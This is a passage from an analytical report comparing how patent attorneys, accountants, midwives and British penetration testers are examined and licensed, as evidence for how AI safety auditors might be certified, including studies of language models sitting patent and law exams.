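The EPO's *Results of first EQE paper F published* presents the paper's pass rate of about 86% as a sign that the reform was working, but the rate could equally mean that the paper was easy. The newer papers may also look easier than A to D because fewer of their candidates had failed before. The old papers were all in their last year, so anyone who still needed to pass one had a reason to try again.

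In 2026, 1,290 people sat at least one of the old main papers, and 535 completed the old examination. Many people sat only some of the papers and did not expect to finish that year, so the difference between the two figures is not a failure rate.

Nine in ten candidates pass the German state examination, but only half of those living in Germany passed paper D. The two groups differ, since those who sat paper D can include EPO examiners, company employees who never trained as a *Patentanwalt*, and people on a second or third attempt. Still, the gap fits the difference in how the two systems are designed. Germany appears to do much of its selecting before training begins, while the EPO admits people whose preparation it has barely seen and fails many of them.

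Results also vary between countries, although everyone sits the same papers. Language must explain some of the variation, because candidates normally answer in English, French or German. But it doesn't explain why 20 of the 24 candidates living in Denmark and 27 of the 38 living in the Netherlands passed paper D, both higher rates than in Germany. Employers in some countries may train candidates better, choose them more carefully or wait longer before letting them sit the examination. Whatever the cause, a common examination has not made preparation uniform, though it does keep poorly prepared people off the list until they can pass.

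### An examination on the law of 31 October

Because patent law changes, each EPO examination covers only legal texts that were in force on 31 October of the previous year. The 2026 session ran from 2 to 12 March, so rule changes in the roughly four months before it could not invalidate a question.

The date is useful partly because the law is written down. The syllabus requires thorough knowledge of the European Patent Convention, the Patent Cooperation Treaty and parts of the Paris Convention, an older treaty on patents and trade marks. It also covers every decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest judicial body, and selected other EPO case law. Candidates need only a general knowledge of relevant national laws. These texts are public, and they change slowly enough that exam papers from a few years ago are still useful practice. An examination for AI auditors could also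 set such a date, but it would first need a comparable body of texts.

The current syllabus also includes the law on European patents with unitary effect, a newer kind that covers a group of EU countries at once. A new subject can therefore be added once legislators have agreed on its rules, so the examiners do not have to guess what those rules will be.

In 2025, candidates could consult live versions of the EPO's legal texts during paper F, according to the tutors' *Foundation paper 2025* (2025). If a rule had changed since October, a candidate could have looked it up correctly and still given the wrong answer for the examination.

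Passing the examination shows that a representative knew the law at the time. Article 134 does not require representatives to retake it when the law changes. That is a reasonable risk if most of the law stays the same and representatives who work with it every day notice the changes.

### Joining the list without an examination

The EPO didn't hold the first EQE until 1979, so its first representatives qualified without it. Article 163 of the original 1973 Convention let national practitioners join the list of representatives during a transitional period. The present Article 134 keeps a similar route for countries that join later.

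For one year after a country joins, its patent practitioners can enter the list without sitting the EQE. They must be nationals of a member state, work in the new member country and have the right to represent others before its patent office. If that country requires no special qualification for this right, they must also have regularly represented others there for at least five years. The EPO's president can waive the five-year requirement for anyone who proves that they acquired the necessary qualification another way.

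The EPO reports that more than 14,000 people have passed the EQE since 1979. There seems to be no published count of how many joined the list without it, either at the start or when new countries joined. Everyone on the list had joined that way until the first candidates passed, so the first examiners could not have met today's rule that committee members must normally have passed the papers themselves.

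The EPO's grandfathering is more generous and tidier than Germany's of 1933. A practitioner who enters the European list this way gets the same rights as someone who passed every paper, whereas the German permit holders lost some of their work. However, the European window closes after a year, unlike the exception Germany introduced in 1949.

The EPO could be this generous partly because many of these people had already qualified under a national system. A German attorney who joined at the start had met requirements that dated back to 1900. For attorneys from countries without such requirements, the EPO could rely only on five years of regular work, which showed that they had kept practising but not how well.

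### AI systems and the EQE

In 2023, tutors gave GPT-4 the legal part of the pre-examination and reported the result in *ChatGTP-4 finds the pre-exam legal part quite challenging*. Khera, Alamian and colleagues reported a larger test in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025). They used 14 models and versions, mostly from 2024. The questions came from pre-examination papers from 2012 to 2024, except 2020, when the pandemic stopped the examination. Each question contained four statements, and the models had to judge each one true or false and explain why.

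OpenAI's o1 did best on the legal questions, with 82% of its answers correct. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 50% on one platform and 55% on another, about what guessing would achieve. Khera and colleagues put the professional standard at 90% on average and concluded that no model would have passed the whole examination. At 82% accuracy per statement, o1 would have judged all four statements correctly in only about 45% of questions (0.82 to the fourth power) if its mistakes were spread at random.

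Patent professionals also read the models' explanations. They valued clear legal reasoning more than a correct final answer, and their judgments did not match the automatic scores well. This matters because a model can mark a statement false for a bad reason and still earn the point.

The test has some weaknesses. The main comparison left out the claim analysis questions because some models could not process so much text and so many diagrams, and only two models attempted whole papers. Khera and colleagues also reported that answers were sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, but they tested this on only one question. The EPO publishes old papers with solutions, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would make their scores too high.

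The bigger problem now is that models have improved greatly since o1, and nobody seems to have published a test of a newer one on paper F or any of the M papers. The closest evidence comes from American law schools. Blair-Stanek, Tobin and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better when they repeated the experiment a year later, but o3's high grades had left little room to improve. A current model might well pass paper F, though these results come from a different kind of law exam.

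M3 will be harder to test, because someone has to judge the quality of a drafted claim. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an AI grader's scores for patent drafts with those of a professional patent attorney. The scores correlated fairly well overall (0.717), but very weakly for the strength of the claims (0.103). The AI grader's claim scores were close to the attorney's on average, but they were a poor guide to which drafts had stronger claims. The study used only one attorney, so we don't know how closely a second would have agreed with the first. Until we do, a high automatic mark for claim drafting would not be good evidence that a model could pass M3.

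If an AI system passed the EQE, that would show that it could find the relevant rules and apply them to facts the examiners had written out. A practising attorney has to get the facts from an inventor who may not know which ones matter, as with the direction of the groove in the shaft seal. The EPO relies on three years of practice to teach candidates to do this.

If a model could pass paper F, human candidates' results would also be harder to trust. Candidates take the examination online, at a place of their choice, while the EPO monitors them through recordings, AI software and human invigilators. A result would show a candidate's own ability only to the extent that the EPO could stop her from using a model.

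## The United States: what happens when a single entry requirement changes

Germany and the EPO both require a technical education, supervised practice and an examination in law, so it is hard to tell which of the three is responsible for their results. American authorities have sometimes changed one requirement without changing the others. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has widened the range of degrees it accepts but kept its examination the same. State governments began requiring future accountants to complete a fifth year of university but kept the same national examination. Researchers have studied the accountants much more thoroughly than the patent attorneys.

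### A degree, 100 questions and no traineeship

An American with the same mechanical engineering degree as the German trainee could apply to the USPTO as soon as she graduated. She would send her transcript, pay $344 in fees and answer questions about her character (USPTO, *General Requirements Bulletin for Admission to the Examination for Registration*, 2025). If the office accepted her degree, she could book the examination at a commercial test centre.

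The examination has 100 multiple-choice questions on patent law and the office's procedures, split into two three-hour sessions. Candidates may look up the official materials on the test computer and need 70% to pass. A lawyer who passes registers as a patent attorney, while the engineer would register as a patent agent. The engineer could then write the claims for a shaft seal the following month without ever having drafted a claim under supervision. Most beginners presumably learn from colleagues at a firm, but the USPTO does not require it.

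USPTO's *Exam results by fiscal year* gives pass rates between 45% and 49% for each year from 2021 to 2025, on roughly 2,000 examinations a year. In Germany, 89% of candidates passed in 2025. The USPTO counts examinations, not people, so someone who fails twice and then passes adds two failures. Even so, the results fit the pattern from Germany and the EPO, where the office with less control over preparation fails more candidates. This is weak evidence for supervised practice, because the examinations also differ in form and in how easily candidates can retake them.

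### Which degrees the USPTO accepts

Degrees in several dozen subjects, such as mechanical engineering, biology and physics, qualify automatically under what the USPTO calls Category A. Graduates in other subjects can use Category B by proving they took enough science, for example 24 semester hours of physics or 30 of chemistry. (A semester hour is one hour of class a week for a semester.) Category C is for people with practical experience. They must have a bachelor's degree and pass the Fundamentals of Engineering test, which state engineering boards run.

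People with an AI auditor's background do not fit these categories well. A computer science degree qualifies automatically only if it is a bachelor of science from an accredited university. A computer scientist with a bachelor of arts can count her courses in algorithms, software design and artificial intelligence towards a 40-hour option in Category B, but she also needs eight hours of natural science. Mathematics courses and courses on technology and policy do not count.

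The USPTO has expanded the Category A list twice in recent years. In 2021, it added 14 degrees, an increase of nearly half according to the law firm Haynes Boone. It also began accepting master's and doctoral degrees and made Category B easier for people who had studied biology. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Expands Category A Patent Bar Admission Criteria* (2026) reports that the office added biomedical science in August 2026. These additions probably reduced paperwork more than they let in new people, since graduates in those subjects could already apply through Category B.

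Every three years, the office reviews the list by looking at applicants who used Category B. In 2026, it considered adding AI degrees but did not. Only one applicant in three years had a degree in applied AI, and none had a degree in AI alone. The office also found that AI programmes vary a lot between universities and that some include several nontechnical courses. So graduates in a new subject can't skip the extra paperwork until enough of them have applied. This delay does little harm in patent work, but a licensing body for AI auditors that worked the same way might recognise the most relevant degrees last.

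### Whom the degree list keeps out

The 2021 changes grew out of a complaint by three US senators, who told the USPTO that outdated standards were keeping qualified women out of the patent bar, the body of people registered to handle patents. According to Haynes Boone, the senators wrote that women made up 18% of the bar and relied on a 2020 study by Mary Hannon, then a law student and patent agent. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, had estimated the same share by matching the first names of 40,640 practitioners with census data. His method left 12.5% of the names unclassified, and women made up 21% of the rest.

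Hannon blamed the USPTO's scientific and technical requirements for the patent bar's gender gap. IPWatchdog's *Solving the Patent Bar Gender Gap Without Lowering the Bar to Eligibility* (2020) objects that she had no evidence that the office had ever turned away a woman because her degree was in, say, biological science rather than biology. Such a woman could use Category B, and a man with the same degree would face the same paperwork.

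Women may still have to take the harder route more often. The law firm Finnegan reports that women were 32% of those who qualified through Category A, and one of its lawyers infers that more women had to take the harder route. She also wonders how many saw the extra requirements and never applied, but nobody knows the number.

Applicant figures suggest that the details of the list explain only a small part of the gap. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Responds to Patent Bar Gender Gap Inquiry* (2021) reports that 34% of people who had applied electronically since October 2019 chose the title "Ms." The senators put women's share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics degrees at about 36%. Women were therefore applying at nearly the rate their degrees would predict, and the 18% probably reflects who joined in earlier decades. The comparison is rough because the 36% combines subjects with many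 women and subjects with few.

Requiring a technical degree at all may matter more than which degrees are on the list. Goldman and Miers (2019), in *Comments regarding the Study of Underrepresented Classes Chasing Engineering and Science*, told the USPTO that the requirement makes practitioners less diverse and that this holds back underrepresented inventors. But women are also scarce in patent work that does not legally require a technical degree. *Gender Inequality in Patent Litigation* (2022) reports that women presented 825 of more than 6,500 oral arguments (12.6%) in patent cases at the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, over about a decade. Lawyers do not have to belong to the patent bar to argue there.

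The pass rate was 45% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021, the month the USPTO lengthened its list of qualifying degrees, and 46% in the next. It might have dropped if the shorter list had been keeping out weak candidates, but this is a poor test because many graduates with the newly listed degrees could have taken the examination anyway. The number of examinations fell at first, then rose to 2,278 in 2025, about 10% more than in 2021.

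### A new degree rule with the old examination

The USPTO made a bigger change in January 2024, when it opened a separate bar for design patents, which protect a product's appearance rather than its function. Applicants need a degree in a subject such as industrial design, architecture or fine art instead of science or engineering. Buccafusco and Curtis (2019) had criticised the older rules for generally excluding people without scientific training from an examination that mainly tests the office's procedures.

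Few designers have applied to join the design patent bar. By February 2026, 47 people had applied and five had registered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Design Patent Bar Plagued by Low Applicant Numbers Two Years In* (2026). The law firm Quarles' *Recap of 2024 U.S. Design Patent Drama* had already mentioned five registrants, so the number may not have grown for about a year. Most of the five are former design patent examiners at the USPTO, which lets some former examiners skip the registration exam.

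One likely obstacle is that designers take the same examination as engineers. Elizabeth Ferrill, a patent lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that about a fifth of the questions in her examination were about the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which does not matter for design patents. Christopher Santone, an industrial designer who qualified, knows others who have failed the examination several times.

Santone also never heard patents mentioned at art school, so the job may be unknown to many designers. A practitioner who can handle only design patents has less to offer an employer, too. The published numbers don't show how many of the other 42 applicants failed, gave up or are still preparing, but dropping the science degree requirement was not enough to bring in many designers. If a regulator wants AI auditors from several backgrounds, it should check whether its examination suits all of them.

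### Whether a patent attorney improves the result

None of this shows whether clients benefit from the entry requirements. The USPTO clearly thinks practitioners are useful, because a rule it published in March 2026 requires foreign applicants and patent owners to use one. *Requirement for Foreign Applicants to use Patent Practitioner* (Karmis, 2026) announced the rule to the office's staff in July. Congress.wiki's *Required Use by Foreign Applicants and Patent Owners of a Patent Practitioner* gives reasons for the rule that include consistency with other countries, efficiency and a better response to false statements and fraud. These reasons are mostly about enforcement. A registered practitioner can lose her registration, which gives the office some power over her even if her clients live abroad.

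Kate Gaudry's *The Lone Inventor* (2012) compared 250 US patent applications from inventors who had a patent attorney or agent with 250 from inventors who represented themselves. Inventors with representation abandoned 35% of their applications, compared with 76% for those without. The patents granted to unrepresented inventors also seemed to have narrower claims.

The gap of 41 percentage points probably exaggerates what the practitioners contributed. Inventors who expect to make money are more likely to hire a practitioner, and an honest attorney will advise a client with a hopeless invention not to spend the money. Someone who files alone because she is short of money may also abandon a good application for the same reason.

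Gaudry's comparison also cannot separate the value of the science degree from that of the examination or of experience. Because the USPTO requires the degree, researchers have no group of registered practitioners without one to study. The design patent bar may eventually provide such a group, but five people are too few. Researchers could instead compare how well the same attorney handles inventions inside and outside her field, as long as clients don't bring her only easy cases outside it. Without such evidence, the case for the degree is plausible but unproven.

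### A fifth year of university for accountants

Accountants offer a better test, because American states raised one of the profession's entry requirements at different times. Only a certified public accountant (CPA) may audit the accounts of a US public company. Candidates used to need 120 semester hours of university study (normally four years), work experience and a pass in a national examination. States then raised the 120 hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year. Florida did so first, in 1983, and every other state eventually followed, 14 of them in 2000.

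The accounting profession itself had asked for the 150-hour rule. In the 1980s, several prominent companies failed soon after auditors had approved their accounts, and Congress held hearings. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wanted to avoid federal regulation, and in 1988 its members voted for the rule, with 84% in favour. The rule applied only to new accountants, who could spend the extra hours on almost anything because most states did not require additional business and accounting courses. An early bill in Oklahoma would have required graduate courses, but it failed after universities that offered only four-year degrees lobbied against it.

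Economists disagree about the effects of such a rule. Some argue that clients cannot judge an accountant's work, so a higher minimum standard protects them. Others, following Milton Friedman, argue that members of a profession use licensing to keep out competitors and that quality hardly changes. Both sides expect fewer people to enter the profession, so researchers have to find a way to measure quality to test which side is right.

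Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used the staggered timing to measure both. He counted the first-time CPA examination candidates from each university between 1984 and 2004. Using a method called difference-in-differences, he compared the change at universities in states that had adopted the rule with the change over the same years in states that had not. A nationwide recession, for example, should affect both groups and so drop out of the comparison.

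The rule reduced the number of first-time candidates by about 15%. Many people had rushed to sit the examination in the year before it took effect, when numbers rose by 21%. But the fall persisted for the next three years, so people taking the examination early was probably not the only cause.

Barrios then compared the decline among weak and strong candidates. The number who failed all four exam sections in one sitting fell by 14%, and the number who passed all four fell by 10%. The difference is not statistically significant. The extra year had put off strong candidates as well as weak ones, perhaps because able graduates give up a higher salary when they stay at university.

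Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have missed this loss and thought the rule was working. In the raw data, the share of candidates who passed everything rose from 16% to 17% under the rule, but the average number of such candidates fell from 3.75 to 2.87 per university at each sitting. The German and European pass rates could mislead in the same way.

*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, 2023) found that the rule reduced entry 13% more among minority candidates than among others. Data on parents' incomes and financial aid suggested that the cost of the extra year was part of the reason.

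To measure quality, Barrios collected the LinkedIn profiles of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states. He matched those who had qualified under the rule with others of the same sex who had started work in the same year but had not been subject to it. The two groups took about the same time to win promotion or become partners, stayed with their employers for similar periods, and left public accounting at similar rates. The job descriptions in their profiles were also about equally hard to read, although supporters of the rule had hoped it would improve accountants' writing.

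Some of these estimates are fairly precise. The rule might have shortened an accountant's time in public accounting by up to 71 days or lengthened it by up to 217 days, but a change of several years is very unlikely.

Promotion is a rough measure of how well someone audits. If every new accountant in a state became slightly better, clients would benefit, but a firm that promotes a fixed share of its accountants would promote them no faster. Barrios reduces this problem by counting moves to more senior jobs at other firms. He also found that accountants with master's degrees won promotion sooner, so promotion can reflect some differences between people.

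The results also changed between versions of the study. An earlier draft of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reported that accountants under the rule earned more and left public accounting faster. The 2021 version has no wage results and finds no difference in departure rates. Both versions found no effect on promotion. The evidence that the extra year reduced entry is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did not affect audit quality.

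The effect on entry may be the more worrying of the two for AI auditing, where suitable people are already rare. A compulsory extra degree could keep some of the best candidates out of the field before anyone knew whether the degree helped.

### Most states open a shorter route

The accounting profession has since changed its mind about the fifth year. In 2025, the AICPA and the association of state licensing boards added a new licensing route to the model law they offer states (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*).

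| Route to a CPA licence | University study | Work experience |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | Graduate degree in accounting | 1 year |
| 150 hours | Bachelor's degree in accounting and 30 more semester hours | 1 year |
| 120 hours, new in 2025 | Bachelor's degree in accounting | 2 years |

All three routes lead to the same examination, so a candidate can now replace a year at university with a year at work. Ohio was the first state to allow this and Virginia the second, according to NYSSCPA's *Virginia, Pennsylvania and Minnesota Move to Expand CPA Licensure Pathways*. Ten states changed their rules on 1 January 2026, according to Going Concern's *These Are the Ten States Where CPA Licensure Rules Changed* (2026). The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy opened its version in August. Maryland added its own in October and kept the older routes, as Slack-Jorgensen's *Maryland Expands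 CPA Licensure Pathways in Push to Address Talent Shortage* (2026) had reported in May. In spring 2026, CFO Brew counted 38 states that had made such changes since 2025, and CFO Dive's tracker puts the number at about 43.

Employers wanted more recruits. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, publicly opposed the 150-hour rule in 2024, and its US chair wrote that "the cost of becoming a CPA has become too high", according to Zank (2025). Firms that need staff have a reason for wanting an easier route, as established accountants had for wanting a harder one. The states' decision to relax the rule is therefore better evidence of a hiring problem than of a useless requirement.

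### A licence that saved lives

Licensing can improve results. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare* (2016), by Anderson, Brown and colleagues, studies American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities began to license them at different times. It uses those differences in timing much as Barrios did, and finds that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 6 to 7%. Mothers' deaths measure quality much more directly than promotions do.

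Many midwives had no formal training before licensing, whereas accountants already needed a degree, work experience and a passing exam score before the extra year was added. A first standard would plausibly do more good than an extra year on top of several existing ones, but comparing two professions so far apart in time cannot prove it.

AI safety auditors, like the midwives before licensing, have no compulsory standard. But by 1900, doctors knew that clean hands and instruments prevented many deadly infections after childbirth, so a licensing board had something useful to require. It is less clear what a board could usefully require of an auditor who has to judge whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate.

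Neither study isolates the effect of an examination. A midwife's licence could combine several requirements, and accountants sat the same examination whether or not they had studied for a fifth year. The case for examining patent attorneys therefore still rests on plausibility.

Researchers may soon have a better way to test the value of supervised practice. Accountants on the new route will have an extra year of work instead of an extra year of study, and they will have passed the same examination as everyone else. Because states are opening the route at different times, researchers can repeat Barrios's comparison, ideally using audit errors to measure quality. These accountants will need several years to complete enough audits to compare. For now, the case for Germany's 34 months of training is reasonable but untested.

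## British penetration testers: certifying people whose subject keeps changing

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, so the owner can fix weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Their work is closer to AI auditing than midwifery or accounting is, because the systems they test keep changing and they have no equivalent of the European Patent Convention to define a good test.

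Three bodies share the job of certifying penetration testers in Britain. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves firms to test government systems under a scheme called CHECK. CREST, a nonprofit whose members are security firms, examines individual testers. The UK Cyber Security Council keeps the profession's register and sets the standard for professional titles.

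### Who may test which systems

According to NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, the scheme is for government departments, other public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. A business outside those groups, such as a supermarket, can hire any tester. *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, a blog post for the firm Pen Test Partners (Cradduck, 2025), calls CHECK mandatory for government and public-sector systems with classified data. Testing those systems is therefore close to a reserved activity, though the government seems to impose the restriction as a customer rather than through a law about who may work as a tester.

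NCSC approves firms and individuals separately. A firm needs Cyber Essentials Plus certification for every system that holds its customers' data. *Becoming a CHECK Provider* (2025), a guide from The Cyber Scheme, which competes with CREST as an examining body, adds that the firm must have at least one qualified team leader and submit two recent test reports by its proposed leader. Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the firm also names one person responsible for the service and one responsible for its technical quality. Its contracts must allow it to give NCSC a copy of each CHECK report, so NCSC can judge firms by their work as well as by their staff's examination results.

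Only testers registered with NCSC may join a CHECK team, and all of them need security clearance.

| CHECK role | Title required | CREST examination at that level | Experience CREST has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team member | Practitioner | Registered Penetration Tester: 2.5-hour practical | 3 years or more |
| Team leader | Principal or Chartered | Certified Tester: 3 hours written, 3 hours practical | 5 to 6 years or more |

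Every test has one team leader, who must be reachable throughout, answers for the team's conduct and signs the report. Leaders qualify in either infrastructure or web applications, and CREST says that anyone leading both kinds of test must pass an examination in each.

CHECK offers one way to certify a team. It examines every member, makes the firm responsible for choosing the right mix of expertise, and holds one person accountable for the result. This would be harder in AI auditing, because everyone CHECK examines is some kind of tester, while an AI audit team might also include a lawyer or a biologist, who would need a different examination.

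### Titles and expiring certificates

In November 2024, NCSC replaced the approved examination that testers had to pass to qualify for CHECK with a requirement to hold a professional title from the Council. Team leaders had until 31 March 2025 to obtain one and team members until 31 March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*. The Council's entry-level Associate title, announced in April 2026 in Cyber Exchange's *UKCSC publish the Associate Cyber Security Professional (ACSP) title*, does not qualify anyone for a CHECK team.

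Testers still have to pass an examination, because a title requires a technical certificate from CREST or The Cyber Scheme. For the two higher titles, the UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023) also requires evidence that the tester can agree the limits of a test with a client, knows the relevant law, understands business risk, keeps accurate records and can explain findings to non-technical people. Candidates need detailed knowledge of at least 80% of the required competences and an acceptable grasp of the rest. Interviewers use the standard to guide their questions, and the Council warns them not to treat it as a checklist. Hardly anything in the standard would go out of date if companies changed their software.

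None of these documents requires a degree. CREST sets no prerequisites for its advanced infrastructure examination, so a self-taught tester can book it. CREST tests technical skill directly rather than relying on a degree, as Germany does.

The technical certificate lasts three years. The UK Cyber Security Council told title holders in its *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (June 2025) that they must keep a valid certificate at their level for as long as they hold the title. A tester with a thirty-year career would have to qualify about ten times, presumably by sitting the examination each time, while a patent attorney on the European list never has to retake the EQE. The Council's *CPD Policy* (2024) also requires at least 25 hours of professional development a year.

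Testing firms have found the renewal rules confusing. In November, Cradduck (2025) wrote in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* that a certificate valid when a tester applied for a title would cover them for three years, even if it expired during that time. That contradicts the Council's letter, which has more authority. Cradduck acknowledged a "grey area" and expected further guidance.

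Expiry only helps if the examination keeps up with the subject. CREST added macOS and containers (a way of packaging software so that it runs the same on any machine) to its advanced infrastructure syllabus in 2024. Containers had been in common use for years by then. A tester could have renewed on time in 2022 without answering a question about them.

NCSC reviews its CHECK standard every year. The standard mostly sets out a method, with few details about particular technologies. For an infrastructure test, the team must at least map the network, find out which services are running, look for weaknesses, exploit them, and see how far an attacker could go from there. NCSC notes that it based its definitions of these steps on the output of a Perplexity language model, whereas patent examiners can quote a treaty for theirs.

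### Finding a hidden file

CREST publishes sample tasks for the Registered Penetration Tester examination. In one, the candidate gets a restricted desktop, like a library computer that is only supposed to open the catalogue. She has to find a file with a particular name and report the code inside it, which CREST calls a trophy.

The candidate might start by listing what the desktop allows. If the only program on the menu is a text editor, she checks whether its window for opening files shows folders that the menu hides. If the administrator has blocked that, she looks for another permitted feature, such as printing or the help pages, that leads somewhere the administrator forgot about. When she reaches the file, she types the code into the answer sheet and earns up to 10 of the 160 marks. To pass the examination, she needs 60% in each of its two parts, infrastructure and web applications.

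Software marks the exam by checking the trophy code. The mark is the same whether the candidate used the editor, the help pages or a trick that CREST's examiners had never seen. The examiners don't need to agree on the best way in, as long as nobody can get the code without finding a way in. A trophy code is either right or wrong, whereas even specialists can struggle to tell what the examiners want in the EQE's written papers.

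Planning a test, assessing risk and writing up findings do not produce a code, so the advanced examination covers them in a two-hour written scenario. CREST's assessors mark it by hand.

The practical task is also easier than real work in one important way, because the candidate knows that the file exists and can be reached. The syllabus covers *known* vulnerabilities, and CREST (2021) told candidates for the older advanced examination that its practical tasks were not meant to replicate real assignments. The current format may be even less realistic, because since 2024 candidates have had to use a machine that CREST provides instead of bringing their own laptops and tools, though they can upload files to it beforehand.

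### The leaked examination notes

A practical examination needs working computer systems with weaknesses built into them. These take effort to build, so examiners are strongly tempted to reuse them. The EPO can publish its old papers because it writes new ones for each session. CREST has to keep its examination systems secret, and in 2020 it emerged that some candidates had disclosed information about them.

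In August 2020, someone posted hundreds of files to GitHub and Dropbox. Some carried the branding of NCC Group, a British security firm and CREST member. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that one folder was called "cheatsheets" and that a note in the files offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". CREST replied that the small amount of exam material in the files was out of date. If so, it was unlikely to give anyone an unfair advantage in 2020, but earlier candidates may have used the notes while they were still current.

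CREST hired an outside investigator, and NCSC helped with the inquiry. The investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and identified 25 files of concern out of about 400, according to Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. Some were "brain dumps" that people had compiled after sitting the examination. After a year, the inquiry concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. CREST held the firm "vicariously responsible" as their employer. It imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group but did not expel it.

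NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and stressed that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew about the breaches or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) reports that CREST found no anomalies to suggest that candidates had benefited. These findings are weak reassurance, because if the notes lifted a borderline candidate just over the pass mark, her result would look like any other narrow pass. The investigator was also examining events from at least six years earlier, and nobody established who had posted the files.

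CREST's handling of the case also drew criticism. Its British chair, a director at NCC Group, stepped aside from the investigation. But the panel that considered the findings and made recommendations came from CREST's executive, which the member firms elect, so NCC Group's peers decided what should happen to it. The Pwnie Awards, a satirical prize and a hostile source, complained in *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021) that the investigator's report stayed confidential. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry lacked ways to hold individuals, firms and certification bodies to account. Germany deals with this problem for patent attorneys by having courts hear disciplinary cases.

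By December 2021, CREST was generating many of the answers as random codes unique to each candidate and drawing the web applications at random from a larger pool. Its notes for candidates list only administrative changes after April 2020, so these protections probably predate the leak. Random codes stop candidates from passing on answers, but not methods. Someone who knows which feature of the restricted desktop the administrator forgot to lock down can go straight to it, whatever code the file contains. CREST says such knowledge is of little use because it constantly updates the examination. That depends on how many systems are in the pool and how often CREST replaces them, and CREST has good reason not to publish either number.

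### Whether certified testers find more flaws

No published study seems to compare certified testers with uncertified ones. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, a 2016 paper by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, reviewed the research and found no empirical review of how well penetration testing worked in practice, let alone of whether certificates improved it.

They also interviewed 54 people who sold, bought or oversaw security tests, mostly in Britain. Clients were getting ambiguous and inconsistent services, with problems mainly at the start and end of the job, when testers agreed what to test and reported what they had found. The trophy tasks don't cover either stage.

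The Council's titles and CREST's written scenario cover scoping and reporting, but Cradduck writes that NCSC's quality checks showed too many CHECK reports were still "tool output dumps", meaning results from scanning software with little interpretation. Approval therefore did not guarantee a good report, though reports from unapproved firms may be worse. NCSC now reviews reports more often, and a team leader whose reports fall short could lose CHECK status.

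A better study would not be hard to design. *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 people by testing experience and gave each of them eight hours on an identical copy of the same network. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use language models. Payments to participants totaled only 40,000 yuan. Researchers could run the same test with pairs in which only one person held a certificate. They could not easily assign certificates at random, so the certified testers might already have been more diligent, but the result would still help someone choosing a tester.

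### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

CHECK suggests that a profession can examine people on method while its subject keeps changing, at least if certificates expire and candidates can demonstrate what they find. This inference is based on how the scheme works, and without evidence on results it shows only that such an examination is feasible.

Demonstration matters on the job as well as in the examination. The NCSC requires testers to "positively confirm" a vulnerability whenever possible. If a tester copies a file from a server that was supposed to be locked, the client can see the file and ask her to do it again, so the client's confidence in the finding depends little on where she trained.

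A tester who finds nothing has no such proof. The system may be secure, or she may have missed something, and good testers miss a lot. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professional testers found a total of 49 different flaws in the same network. Each person found between 3 and 13, so even the most productive missed almost three-quarters of them. Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. This does not mean the testers were bad at their jobs, since the network was large, their time was limited, and all of them found at least one critical flaw. But a client who had hired only the person with three findings would have left at least 46 flaws unfixed.

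NCSC says, in guidance reproduced on the website Cybertzar, that a clean result from a well-scoped test can give confidence that the tested parts had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities on the day. Turner reports in *NCSC Shares Advice on How to Really Challenge Pen Testers* that NCSC has also advised that complex systems are rarely free of vulnerabilities, and that testers without experience of industrial equipment can overlook the flaws specific to it. This limits what any practical examination can test. Examiners can plant a flaw and see who finds it, but they cannot test who correctly calls a complex system safe, because they cannot build one that they know has no flaws.

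AI auditors face the same difficulty. A tester who gets a model to help with a cyberattack has shown that it can, but if she fails, the model may be unable to help or she may not have found the right way to ask. An examination with planted flaws might identify people who are good at finding dangerous behaviour, though a three-year certificate would probably last too long in a field that changes this fast. But the public mostly wants to know whether a developer is right that its model is safe enough, and an auditor needs more than skill at finding flaws to answer that.

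## Illinois and California: required audits and a public register

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to have a yearly audit. The person who signs the audit report will not need to have passed any examination, whereas a British tester must pass one before leading a CHECK team and signing its report. California will keep a register of AI auditors and allow only those on it to sell certain audits, but it does not require frontier developers to buy one.

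### Whom the Illinois Act covers

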